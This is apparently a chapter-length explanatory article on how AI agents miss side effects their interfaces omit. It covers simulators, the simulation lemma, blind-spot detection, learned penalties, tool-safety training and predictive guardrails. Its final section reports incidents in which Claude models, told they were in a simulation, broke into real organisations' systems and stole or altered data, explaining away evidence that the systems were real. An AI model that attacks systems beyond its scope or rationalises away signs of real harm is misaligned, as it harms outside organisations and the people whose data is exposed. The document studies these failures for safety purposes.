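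Suppose the twin predicts an air temperature of −17.6 °C and the sensor reads −17.0 °C, a residual of 0.6 °C. If the twin adds 0.5 of the residual to its air estimate and 0.1 to its estimate of the food's core, the estimates rise by 0.3 °C and 0.06 °C. Eight such residuals in a row would raise the core estimate by about half a degree. These updates correct drift and can also track a quantity that no sensor measures, provided the twin has a variable for it and an equation that links it to the sensor.

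The link can mislead because an open door also warms the air. The twin could attribute warming from open doors, as on Monday, to warm pallets, as on Tuesday. A door switch or delivery records would help distinguish the two causes. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of models that agents consult before they act, warns that a confidently wrong model can be worse than none. The store's twin should therefore report a range for the core temperature, and the agent should base its decisions on the upper end of that range.

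Tests of the walking robot's thermal model indicate how long a good model can run between corrections. In each test, the model started from the first sensor readings and ran without further corrections, in one case for almost three hours. The error over the twelve motors never exceeded 1.25 °C. The model also estimated the body's temperature, but there was no sensor to check that estimate against. Ségas and colleagues plan to run the model live and slow the robot down when it predicts overheating, which would make the model a full digital twin.

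### How far small errors can move a score

However carefully a builder fits and corrects a simulator, small errors remain, and an agent makes many decisions in a row. The *simulation lemma* limits how far those errors can shift the agent's score. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, prove a version that also covers agents with memory:

|*J*_real(π) − *J*_sim(π)| ≤ *R*_max × Σₜ E[εₜ].

*J* is the expected score of policy π, and scores range from 0 to *R*_max. The step error εₜ is the largest difference between any next-step event's probability in the real system and its probability in the simulator. The sum runs over all decisions, and the average E is over the situations this agent reaches in the real system.

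We can see why it holds by running the real system and the simulator side by side from the same start, with the same actions as long as their histories match. Their random outcomes can be paired so that the two runs diverge at each step with probability εₜ. The scores are equal unless the runs diverge, in which case they differ by at most *R*_max. The probability that the runs ever diverge is at most the sum of the step errors.

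The store's agent makes 96 decisions a day. With a step error of 0.001,

96 × 0.001 = 0.096,

so the expected score can be off by up to 9.6 per cent of its maximum. If the most the agent could save in a day is 50 euros, the simulator's forecast may be wrong by 4.80 euros. (When the error is the same at every step, the exact probability of parting is 1 − 0.999⁹⁶, or 9.2 per cent, so the simple sum is close.) Over a week of 672 decisions the limit grows to 67 per cent, and from 1,000 decisions on it says nothing. The true error may be much smaller, since the lemma assumes that every mistake costs as much as possible.

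Like the sim-to-real gap, the lemma covers only what the score includes. If the score is money saved on electricity, a thaw changes neither side of the inequality. Subtracting the value of spoiled food from the score makes the bound cover thawing, but then the simulator must predict it. A simulator that doesn't model food gives thawing a probability of zero, so its step error is at least as large as the real probability that food thaws at that step. A step error measured only on the air sensor and the power meter would miss this error.

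A simulator's average accuracy also depends on which situations it is averaged over. An agent that behaves differently from the old controller reaches different situations, where the simulator may be much less accurate.

### Two lamps in Cairo

Ahmed and Khalil used the lemma to analyse a simulator they had built from a real failure. In October 2026 they had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI language model, manage two paid workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to get as many USB desk lamps built as it could, and it got two built.

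The lamp was an LED module that a technician wired to a socket for 50 pounds, mounted on a folding phone stand that cost 180 pounds. The shop had five stands, and the model bought one. It later paid 600 pounds for labour and 865 for rides to have six more lights wired on the other side of the city, but it never bought stands for them, and the second lamp stood on folded card. Shops, traffic and the workers' mistakes also caused delays, but Ahmed and Khalil judge that the model's own decisions held it back more.

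Memphis is a simulated version of the first two shifts, built from the transcripts. A language model plays the workers, the shops and the city, using a file of facts that includes the prices and stock the workers saw at real businesses. For things nobody saw, such as the stock of other shops, a program draws new plausible values for each version of the city, a form of domain randomisation.

By default, the language model made the city too easy. An early version required five lamps, and an agent delivered them by fixing light strips inside cardboard tubes. Every lamp worked, even though the agent had never tested the design. Ahmed and Khalil therefore counted the setbacks in the real chats and told the model to reproduce them at the same rates. The simulated workers still made only trivial mistakes, so a separate program now decides at random when and how a worker makes a mistake.

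Across five versions of the city, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.0 lamp delivered. A one-page hint on where to buy parts and who could wire them raised this to 9.2. Claude Opus 5.5, which ran three times in each version, averaged 2.2 lamps without the hint and 4.6 with it. The task was therefore achievable in the simulator, and much of GPT-6.1 Sol's difficulty seems to have come from not knowing how to find parts and organise the work. The smaller gain for Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to interpret, because Ahmed and Khalil wrote the hint around the other model's mistakes. Both agents often repeated errors from the real attempt, such as giving up the search for stands too early, but this is partly because the simulator makes stands scarce, as they were in Cairo.

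#### Bias, estimation error and coverage error

Ahmed and Khalil divide the step error into three parts, and each needs a different remedy.

A simulator shows *bias* when it departs from the facts it was given. In one run, the simulated technician refused three times to wire another batch of lights, although the facts allowed it. More data from Cairo would not prevent this, but an audit can find it. A separate language model audited every run and estimated a 45 per cent chance that this refusal lowered the number of lamps.

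*Estimation error* comes from having few observations. Technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 85 per cent. Estimating it to within 10 points either way would take about 65 cases, or 13 more projects like this one. Ahmed and Khalil check for this error by comparing setback rates in the chats with those in the simulation.

| Setback | Real project | Simulation, ten final runs with GPT-6.1 Sol |
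|---|---|---|
| Shop cannot meet the first request for an item | 12 of 19 | 289 of 348 |
| Long car ride takes longer than the app's estimate | 4 of 6 | 44 of 44 |
| Technician or shop misses a promised wiring time | 3 of 5 | 6 of 26 |
| Claim about a part turns out to be wrong | 4 of 9 | 10 of 38 |

The third row led them to a mistake in the facts file. All six missed promises came from one shop, while the wiring technicians were on time in all 20 cases. Each simulated technician had done exactly what the file said, so no audit could have caught the mistake. It made the hinted runs look slightly better, by an estimated 0.04 lamps per run if real delays last up to an hour and 1.2 to 2.3 lamps per run if they last about two hours.

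*Coverage error* is simulator error in situations nobody observed when the simulator was built. Ahmed and Khalil state that "none of our checks measures it". Their audits compare the simulation with the file, and the rates compare it with the chats, but neither the file nor the chats cover streets the workers never visited. As a rough guide, they looked at log entries that name a business. About 75 per cent of these entries with the hint, and 67 per cent without it, name only businesses from the real project. These figures overstate coverage, because some values in those entries are still invented. The simulated workers also can't find a shop that is missing from the file.

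Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that it is unknown whether a good score in Memphis means good results with real workers. The score also counts only finished lamps. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 delivered seven lamps and had 17 tested lights left over, but this waste did not lower its score.

The store's agent would encounter coverage error on its first night. The old thermostat held −18 °C for years, so the logs contain no data on how the plant behaves when an agent chills the room to −26 °C. Frost may form faster, and the compressor may run outside its intended range. Only trials at those temperatures, run in small steps with an engineer present, would provide the missing data.

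### Agents that exploit the simulator's mistakes

Training makes coverage error worse because it selects for high scores, whether they come from a real improvement or from a mistake in the simulator. It therefore tends to produce policies that the simulator scores too highly, as happened with the lamps in card tubes.

Simulators that learn from data are especially exposed. Builders usually train them to be accurate on average, and a simulator can be right in 99 per cent of cases and wrong in the one case that a policy learns to repeat. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose to choose the simulator whose worst error is smallest:

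min over simulators of max over policies π of |*V*_real(π) − *V*_sim(π)|,

where *V* is the value of a policy, meaning its expected total of discounted rewards. To find the policies that reveal the largest errors, they train a second agent whose reward is the simulator's error. It acts in the real environment, goes where predictions fail and brings back data, and then the builder retrains the simulator and the cycle repeats. Dann and colleagues prove that, if values change smoothly from state to state, the worst gap in value is at most a constant times the highest score this error-seeking agent could achieve.

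In five control tasks, the method cut prediction error in the most sensitive situations, such as a foot hitting the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. Average error fell in four of the tasks but rose in the fifth, a pendulum, from 0.055 to 0.076. In a separate test on four tasks, policies trained only in the learned simulator scored close to the best possible in the "real" environment on all four, while policies from a conventionally trained simulator failed on three.

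The "real" environment in these tests was itself a physics simulator, MuJoCo, and the method took a million steps in it. At one decision every 15 minutes, the store would need more than 28 years to take that many steps. An agent that looks for situations where predictions fail is also dangerous to connect to real food, so it would need the limits on actions from the previous section.

A more basic problem for omitted effects is that the adversarial method improves only the predictions that affect the reward. Dann and colleagues present this as an advantage. In their example of a room with a television showing static, a simulator that ignores the static is perfect for their purpose, because the static doesn't change the value of any policy. If the reward is the electricity bill, the core temperature of the food is also irrelevant except where it affects the power drawn. The method can help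 with omitted effects only after the builder has measured them and put them in the reward.

### Simulators that learn from video

The newest simulators contain no physical equations. DreamDojo, a model from Nvidia, learned from videos of people handling objects and then from recordings of particular robots. Given an image and a series of robot movements, it generates a video of what would happen next.

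*DreamDojo* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.995 between success in the generated videos and success in reality. The test used one task, in which a robot moves fruit from a table into a bag. The researchers ran several versions of one policy, taken from different points in its training, in 20 scenes each for about 80 seconds per scene. They then generated videos from the same starting images, and people scored the real runs and the videos by the number of fruits in the bag, with five counting as 100 per cent. The correlation compares the versions' average scores.

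This makes DreamDojo useful for comparing versions of a policy, but a high correlation does not mean that the predicted success rates are right. If three policies succeed 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time and a simulator predicts 50, 70 and 90 per cent, the correlation is 1 even though each prediction is 30 points too high. DreamDojo's predicted success rates were often too high, which the researchers attribute to its difficulty in generating subtle failures.

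The correlation also doesn't measure side effects. If the robot squeezes a pear too hard and drops it into the bag, both the real trial and the video count as successes, and the bruise may not show until the next day. Side effects can also be missed when the simulator is used to choose actions. In another experiment, DreamDojo generated a video of each possible movement, and a second model chose the one that seemed closest to completing the current part of the task. For one group of policies, this raised real success by 17 per cent over the best single version. But selecting for the quickest progress doesn't favour a gentle grip. To penalise bruising, the builder would need to measure it, for example with a force sensor in the gripper or by inspecting the fruit a day later, and train the simulator to predict those measurements along with the images.

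## How to train agents to recognise and predict omitted effects

Even a simulator that models the food and counts compressor starts will omit something, so an agent trained in it will misjudge some real situations. A person standing in the store can see things the agent's readings don't show. The agent can learn from that person's judgements which readings to distrust, and ask for help in those cases.

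### Learning where the blind spots are

A *blind spot* is an interface state that looks ordinary to the agent but matches at least one real situation in which its chosen action does costly harm. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define it using an *oracle*, which is a person, or a machine with better sensors, that knows the full real state. Let *A*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if the oracle finds action *a* unacceptable in real state *s*, and 0 otherwise. An interface state *o* is a blind spot if

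there is a real state *s* with obs(*s*) = *o* and *A*(*s*, π(*o*)) = 1.

The agent keeps the policy it learned in simulation and uses a limited number of the oracle's judgements to train a second model, which estimates the probability that each interface state is a blind spot. Retraining the policy would only replace one mistake with another, because the retrained policy would raise the set-point on both of the earlier afternoons or on neither.

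The judgements can come from three sources:

- *Random observations.* The oracle judges what the agent would do in real states picked at random. This covers the states evenly, but nobody supervises a real machine this way, so it serves only as a comparison.
- *Demonstrations.* The oracle does the task, and the agent notes where it would have acted differently. The oracle can review those differences afterwards and mark the ones that matter.
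- *Corrections.* The agent does the task while the oracle watches and stops it before an unacceptable action. This needs constant attention.

All three give noisy labels, because one interface state can correspond to many real ones. The oracle may approve an action on Monday and reject it on Tuesday, and the agent records both labels under the same readings. A single rejection proves that the state is a blind spot, but an approval doesn't rule one out, since another real state with the same readings may still be dangerous. Unreviewed demonstrations also add false warnings, for instance when the expert sets −17 °C and the agent would have set −16 °C, but both are fine.

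#### Combining the labels

Ramakrishnan and colleagues combine the labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm:

1. For each interface state, take the share of unacceptable labels as a first guess at the probability that it is a blind spot.
2. From these guesses, estimate how common blind spots are and how often blind spots and safe states each produce an unacceptable label.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability for every state.
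4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

When the oracle judges the agent's own actions, a safe state never produces an unacceptable label. If α is the share of states that are blind spots, and a blind spot produces an unacceptable label with probability *q*, then after *n* approvals and no rejections the probability of a blind spot is

α(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [α(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1 − α].

In the earlier example, the air is at −18 °C, power costs 30 cents and the plant is drawing 8 kilowatts. The agent wants to raise the set-point to −14 °C, and an engineer checks the pallets with a probe before judging the change. Suppose α is 0.2 and the pallets are warm on one in 50 afternoons with these readings, so *q* is 0.02. Ten approvals lower the probability only from 20 to 17 per cent, and a hundred lower it to 3 per cent. The engineer would need 149 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding a warm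 pallet at least once.

The algorithm may be far too confident about such a state because it fits one value of *q* to all blind spots, so rare harms need their own checks. For example, if most of the store's blind spots do harm half the time, *q* will be near 0.5, and ten approvals will reduce the estimate to 0.02 per cent.

#### From labels to questions

A *random forest*, a set of decision trees that vote, extends the estimates to states nobody has labelled. Because blind spots are usually rare, a classifier could score well by labelling every state safe, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues repeat the blind-spot examples until both classes are the same size. This repetition makes the classifier overestimate risk, so they set aside 30 per cent of the data and use it to choose the threshold at which the share of flagged states matches the estimated share of blind spots. During operation, the agent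 asks the oracle what to do whenever the predicted probability of a blind spot exceeds the threshold.

This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent reads. An agent with no variable for ambulances may still learn to ask about large white vehicles. In the store, warm pallets may cause unusually high power draw, but nothing the agent reads would reveal that the fans are keeping a neighbour awake.

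Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two games, using a program as the oracle. In Catcher, the agent learned to catch falling fruit, then met harmful fruit that looked the same to it. In Flappy Bird, it learned to fly high before passing between pipes, but flying high was dangerous near copper pipes, and the agent could not see what the pipes were made of. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, while a lenient one also accepted somewhat worse actions. The table gives the Flappy Bird results.

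| How the agent learned when to ask | Reward, strict oracle | Share of steps with a question | Reward, lenient oracle | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.8 | 0% | −316.2 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, unreviewed | −197.8 | 20% | −186.5 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | −151.2 | 25% | −373.5 | 5% |
| Corrections | −147.2 | 21% | −125.4 | 14% |

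With corrections from the lenient oracle, the agent recovered 58 per cent of the difference between never asking and always asking, while asking in only 14 per cent of steps. With reviewed demonstrations from the same oracle, it did worse than if it had never asked. The demonstrator flew low from the start, and the reviewer accepted the agent's different choices in those early, harmless states. The agent therefore did not ask, and flew high into the danger.

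Training on an expert's corrections can leave the most dangerous states unlabelled. In the Catcher experiments in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), the expert steered the agent away before it reached those states, so the agent collected no labels there. If it later started a game close to a harmful fruit, it had not learned to move away. The 2020 version of the method estimates which states would have followed without the correction and extends the warning to them. It also adds some corrections to the demonstrations. Imperfect demonstrators were better teachers in some tests because their mistakes took them to a wider range of states.

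The classifiers were far from reliable. An F1 score of 1 means that a classifier finds every blind spot without a false alarm. In Catcher, classifiers trained on the lenient oracle's corrections scored 0.52 on states without labels. Those trained on demonstrations scored 0.15 to 0.27, and those trained on random observations scored 0.70 to 0.83.

In the earlier example, raising the set-point for an evening saves 6 euros but has a one-in-50 chance of spoiling a 2,000-euro pallet. If a check with a probe costs 3 euros of someone's time, checking every evening earns 49 × 6 − 50 × 3 = 144 euros per 50 evenings. If the model can use the readings to identify the only ten evenings that need a check, the store earns 49 × 6 − 10 × 3 = 264 euros. The extra 120 euros disappear if the model misses more than about 6 per cent of the warm deliveries. The standard threshold gives equal weight to a missed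 danger and a needless check. The store should set a much lower one, because a check is worth its cost whenever the chance of spoilage exceeds about 0.15 per cent.

Asking for help doesn't give the agent the variable it lacks. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) therefore first use demonstrations to find features that the human relies on and the agent lacks, then train the blind-spot model and pass control between human and agent. In the store, comparing the engineer's set-points with the agent's might show that the engineer's choices depend on whether a lorry has come, which would be a good reason to give the agent the delivery log.

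### Learning a penalty from people's judgements

An agent's reward can also include people's judgements, so that the agent avoids a side effect without asking each time. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot starts by assuming that none of its actions has side effects. It uses people's answers to label actions as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10. A random forest extends these labels to new states, and the robot plans with a weighted combination of its task reward and the learned penalty.

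How a person is asked for feedback affects what the robot learns. If a person only approves or disapproves, the robot treats every disapproved action as severe. If a person picks the safer of two actions, the robot marks the other as unacceptable even when both were safe. Asking how severe each effect is avoids the first mistake but takes more effort.

Anand and Saisubramanian's method chooses both where and how to ask. It groups states with similar features and asks more questions in groups where the last answers contradicted the robot's predictions. It then picks the format with the highest value of

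ψ / (*V* × *C*) + √(log *t* / (*n* + ε)).

Here ψ is the chance that the person will answer in that format, *C* is the effort it takes, and *V* is how much the robot's predictions still disagreed with the answers after it last used the format. *n* is the number of answers received in that format, *t* is the number of rounds of questions, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, so the second term is larger for formats the robot has rarely used. In simulations of four tasks, the robot learned to reduce side effects using a limited number of queries.

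The method assumes that people answer at once and correctly, and it covers only immediate side effects. A shop assistant who approves a set-point at six o'clock can't yet know whether the food will thaw by ten, or whether ice crystals will spoil its texture in three weeks. The store should keep a record of every decision, so that someone who opens a damaged pack can label the decisions that led to it. Even with those labels, a penalty learned from the agent's readings can't distinguish Monday from Tuesday, because the readings don't show how the two days differed.

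### Changing the surroundings instead of the agent

People's judgements may be more useful for rearranging the room than for giving the agent feedback. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared the two approaches, using the example of a robot that dirtied a rug while pushing a box. When the person changes the room, the agent shows them sample runs and plans again after each change, so they can check the result and reverse a change that doesn't help.

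In the box-pushing simulation, the person could choose from 24 changes to the room, such as covering the rug or moving a vase to a corner. Five sample runs were enough to find a change that prevented the damage. Trying three dissimilar changes worked as well as considering all 24. 500 pieces of feedback did not help when the agent applied them only to the exact actions a person had rejected. The agent often replaced a rejected action with one that was just as harmful. Learning to predict harm in new states helped, but less than changing the room did.

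Changing the surroundings also scales better than giving feedback. In a driving simulation with up to 300 cars, a pothole needed filling only once, whereas feedback required someone to watch each car.

This approach suits omitted effects well, because changing only variables the agent doesn't use doesn't change its behaviour. The robot has no variable for the rug, so removing the rug cannot alter its route, and nobody has to retest the agent. The store's separate freezer for warm deliveries is almost as separate from the agent's variables, but warm pallets would no longer load the main plant. That would slightly alter the agent's power readings, so a short test would still be sensible.

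Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about such changes and analysed 180 valid responses for each of two scenarios. About 74 per cent said they would lay a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5 per cent said they would install a pothole sensor for a self-driving car. Of those who said yes, 64 per cent would pay 10 dollars for the sheet and 62 per cent would pay 50 dollars for the sensor. People may do less than they say when they have to buy and lay the sheet. The method is meant for nuisances, not dangers, and somebody has to notice the side effect before anyone can design a remedy.

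### What language models know about their tools

A language model may have information about effects its interface omits, because its training text covers freezers, compressors and food poisoning. It can generate a warning that thawed food should not go back into the freezer even if no tool returns a core temperature. The difficulty is getting it to use this information when it calls a tool.

Kovalenko and Redchych label each tool by whether it computes, reads, writes or destroys. They trained small models to follow rules based on those labels, such as asking for confirmation before a destructive call. Their training data came from a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendars, email and tasks. A program generated 2,988 tasks with correct solutions and recorded each solution in two formats, one with a single call per turn and one with several. The researchers added about 15,000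 public examples of tool use and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

The untrained model completed 53 per cent of 498 new tasks in the office and made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. The first trained version completed 99 per cent and broke none of the rules. Kovalenko and Redchych then moved the models to an online shop with 17 tools that none of the training tasks had used.

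| Version of the model | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on the office, with cleaned public data | 82.6% | 24 |
| Same, with effect labels in the tool descriptions and some tools renamed | 83.9% | 19 |
| Same as the second row, with extra examples of declining when the tools do not fit | 73.9% | 64 |
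| Second row, then trained to prefer good actions over bad ones | 67.1% | 5 |

Training made the model better at shopping and more likely to spend money without asking. The model in the second row never saw the effect labels, so it seems to have learned to ask for confirmation when it saw the names of the office tools. Showing it the labels reduced unconfirmed calls from 24 to 19, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Kovalenko and Redchych think the training data would have to show destructive tools under many more names. The version in the last row was the most careful, but it completed fewer tasks than the untrained model.

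Three other small models showed the same pattern. After training, their unconfirmed calls in the shop rose from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6, and from 2 to 39. Before training, these models completed few tasks, so they had fewer chances to make mistakes.

The models also failed to ask for missing information. When two contacts had the same first name, the correct response was to ask which one the user meant, but no version completed any of those tasks. One trained version invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 cases. The store's agent faces a similar ambiguity when the pallets could be warm or cold, but its readings don't show that there are two possibilities.

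A model that learns to confirm changes made with a tool called "set_temperature" may not do so on a different controller, where the same operation is named "write_register". The builder should test the model on tools kept out of training, and should count unconfirmed calls before and after training. Having the client refuse any call labelled destructive until a person has confirmed it is safer still, because this doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

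### Predicting consequences before acting

Builders can also use a language model's knowledge by having it predict what an action would do before the agent takes it. They call the predictor a *world model*. It may be the same language model that chooses the actions, given a different prompt.

#### Predictions as a safety check

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three arrangements in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In the first, the agent acted without predictions. In the second, it could consult a predictor but could ignore it. In the third, a gate checked the agent's proposed actions and sent back any predicted to be risky for revision. Four models performed digital workflows and simulated household tasks, and each model normally served as its own predictor. The table compares results without predictions to results with the gate. The first two measures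 are scores out of 100, and the last is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed all the safety checks.

| Acting model | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
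| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate improved safety for all four models in the workflows, though three of them completed less of their work. In the household tasks, which are closer to physical side effects, only one model improved. The gate also multiplied the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by about 6.3 in the workflows and 3.2 in the household tasks. *DreamGuard* (2026) notes that many existing methods run a language model's reasoning before each action, and it presents another system for checking agents' actions that aims to reduce this extra processing.

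Optional predictions helped less. In the workflows, the models consulted the predictor in 25 to 47 per cent of runs and usually changed their action afterwards, but at most a fifth of the cases counted as safety improvements. Two of the four models scored lower on safety than they had without predictions. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor.

Poor predictions were part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested seven predictors on recorded runs and found that a predictor could have high accuracy and still miss many dangers. If 5 actions in 100 are dangerous, a predictor that labels every action safe is right 95 per cent of the time. Several predictors also found far fewer of the dangers more than one action ahead. Thawing food and compressor wear are delayed effects of this kind.

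Better predictions would not have been enough, however, because the agents didn't reliably use their content. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor's feedback to Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text, the agent's workflow safety score rose by another 3.5 points while completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. The safety score mainly counts broken rules, so an agent that does very little can score well. Some of the gate's benefit may therefore come from obstructing the agent, regardless of the feedback's content.

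In another test, the gate ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the actual result. Safety was 84.7, about the same as with the model's own predictions. Each report was correct but covered only one action, so the agent could still break a rule later. Some agents also treated a reassuring prediction as permission and stopped checking for themselves.

#### What a model's own prediction adds

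*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) examined single decisions more closely, using ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds, heats, cools, cleans and moves household objects. At each of 1,590 decision points, a model rated four possible actions, and a planning program with full information identified the best one. Chen and Chen changed only the note that came with each action.

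| Note with each action | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 27 billion | Gemma, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% correct | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Prediction by Qwen | 72.6% | – | 84.3% |
| What would really happen | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

Giving the models the true outcome raised their accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so they could use good information, but their own predictions didn't help. In one case, Llama was at a bin where it had just seen the CD it needed. It predicted that going to that bin would reveal the CD, so it rated this pointless move above picking the CD up. Llama predicted success for 86 per cent of the impossible actions. The larger models recognised most impossible actions, but mainly ones they would have avoided anyway. Qwen's predictions helped Llama because they contained information that Llama lacked.

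Predictions looked more useful over whole games, but most of the benefit seems to have come from reminding the agent of its own history when it had to choose. Qwen solved 81.3 per cent of 134 games when it rated actions without notes, 90.3 per cent with its own predictions and 88.8 per cent with the true outcomes. It solved 87.3 per cent with a note that predicted nothing and only repeated what it had last seen in each place. With predictions, Gemma also improved, from 70.9 to 76.9 per cent, but it did as well, at 77.6 per cent, when it took its first choice without rating anything.

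These scores measure task success, not safety, but one part of the experiment resembles the problem of omitted effects. In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to look somewhere the agent had not yet been, so it could not yet see the useful fact. In those decisions, giving the models the true outcome raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points, while using their own predictions changed it by between −3 and +2. Qwen's predictions did reflect some knowledge of where things are usually kept. When it followed a prediction that an object would be in a new place, the object was there 32 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for first visits without predictions.

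The store's agent would have the same limitation. A language model can predict that a higher set-point will thaw any warm pallets, but the readings don't show whether any pallets are warm. A gate that acts on the prediction will therefore block the change either on both Monday and Tuesday or on neither day.

#### When looking ahead did help

Chen and Chen cite the web agent WebDreamer, which completed 37 per cent of tasks when it predicted the results of its clicks and 26 per cent when it didn't. The best positive evidence that prediction improves safety comes from *SafePred* (2026), which used predictions to guard an agent operating a computer. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and several other models were tested as the predictor. Predictors of every size improved safety, and the strongest also raised task success. A predictor with 8 billion parameters, trained on a larger model's predictions, did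 about as well on safety as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

This success may be partly due to the predictor knowing things the agent doesn't, as was the case when Qwen's predictions helped Llama. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Zhao and colleagues paired Qwen3.5-27B with other predictors, the gate still made the agent safer but reduced the work it completed. *SafePred* attributes its remaining failures to weak reasoning and to gaps in the written safety policy. A policy about passwords and deleted files would not lead any predictor to warn about a compressor.

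For physical equipment, the predictor therefore needs the effects register in its prompt and at least one source of information that the agent lacks. The store could use the thermal model of the food for this, with the delivery log and a probe reading as inputs. The language model would identify which missing fact could change the decision. Before raising the set-point, it would check whether a lorry has come since noon and, if so, wait until someone has put a probe in the new pallets.

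## When an agent takes the real world for a simulation

A delivery log and a temperature probe help protect food only if the agent treats the food as real. Agents are trained and tested in simulators, where no real food can spoil, and then use the same tools on real equipment. An agent that mistakes the equipment for a simulator may correctly predict that raising the set-point will thaw the food, and still raise the set-point.

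An accurate simulator makes it easier for an agent to mistake the real world for a simulation. If the simulator reproduces the store's readings exactly, then obs(*s*_real) = obs(*s*_sim), and the agent can't tell from the interface state which of the two it is connected to, so it has to rely on what people tell it. In 2026 several language models attacked real computer systems that they described as simulated, or as part of an exercise. All the harm was digital, so these cases show how an agent can misjudge its situation, but not what happens when such an agent controls machinery.

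### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Developers use these exercises to measure a model's hacking ability before release, and they switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during three such exercises. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described a fourth incident and examined the first three much more closely.

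Every prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. No prompt listed the systems in scope.

| Model | Harm to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Harmful software ran on 15 outside systems, and the model got into a security company's database | The session timed out while the model prepared another attempt |
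| Internal research model | The model broke into one company's system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model took user records from a real company and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, changed some | The company's service stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model took over an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |

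Anthropic believes that all 15 systems in the Mythos 5 case belonged to security firms that install new software to inspect it, which limited the damage. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. The search doesn't show how common the behaviour is, because few of those runs can have combined an open connection with a task the model could not finish.

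### How the cases differ

Anthropic studied three of the incidents by *resampling*. Researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the transcript, change the evidence it sees, and count how often it still takes the harmful action. A second model simulates the results of the first model's commands, so the replays affect nobody.

#### Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Mythos 5 reached the real internet early in its run. Soon after committing to its plan, it reasoned that carrying out the plan on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet must be simulated, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, which was in fact the correct year.

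The false prompt was a reason to expect a simulation, but evidence can outweigh a prompt. An agent should update its odds by

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | real) / P(evidence | simulated).

Suppose the prompt leaves the agent with odds of 1 to 99 that the network is real. One sign that is ten times as likely on a real network as on a simulated one raises the probability from 1 to about 9 per cent. A second independent sign of the same strength raises it to about 50 per cent, and a third raises it to about 91 per cent.

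Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system when it saw them separately. Anthropic showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning treated about 1 per cent of the outputs as signs of a real system and 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and did not address whether the rest were real.

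Stronger evidence that the network was real changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. When researchers added such evidence just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It acted outside the practice network in about 45 per cent of replays with or without this evidence. Only a line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22 per cent of replays.

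Researchers also reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction.

It is unclear whether the model's statements were sincere. When it admitted some chance of real harm and a researcher asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or cut back in 7 per cent. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the translation described the surroundings as real. The translations can contain fabrications, so this is weak evidence that the model had doubts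 it didn't write down.

#### The research model tested the question and misread the answer

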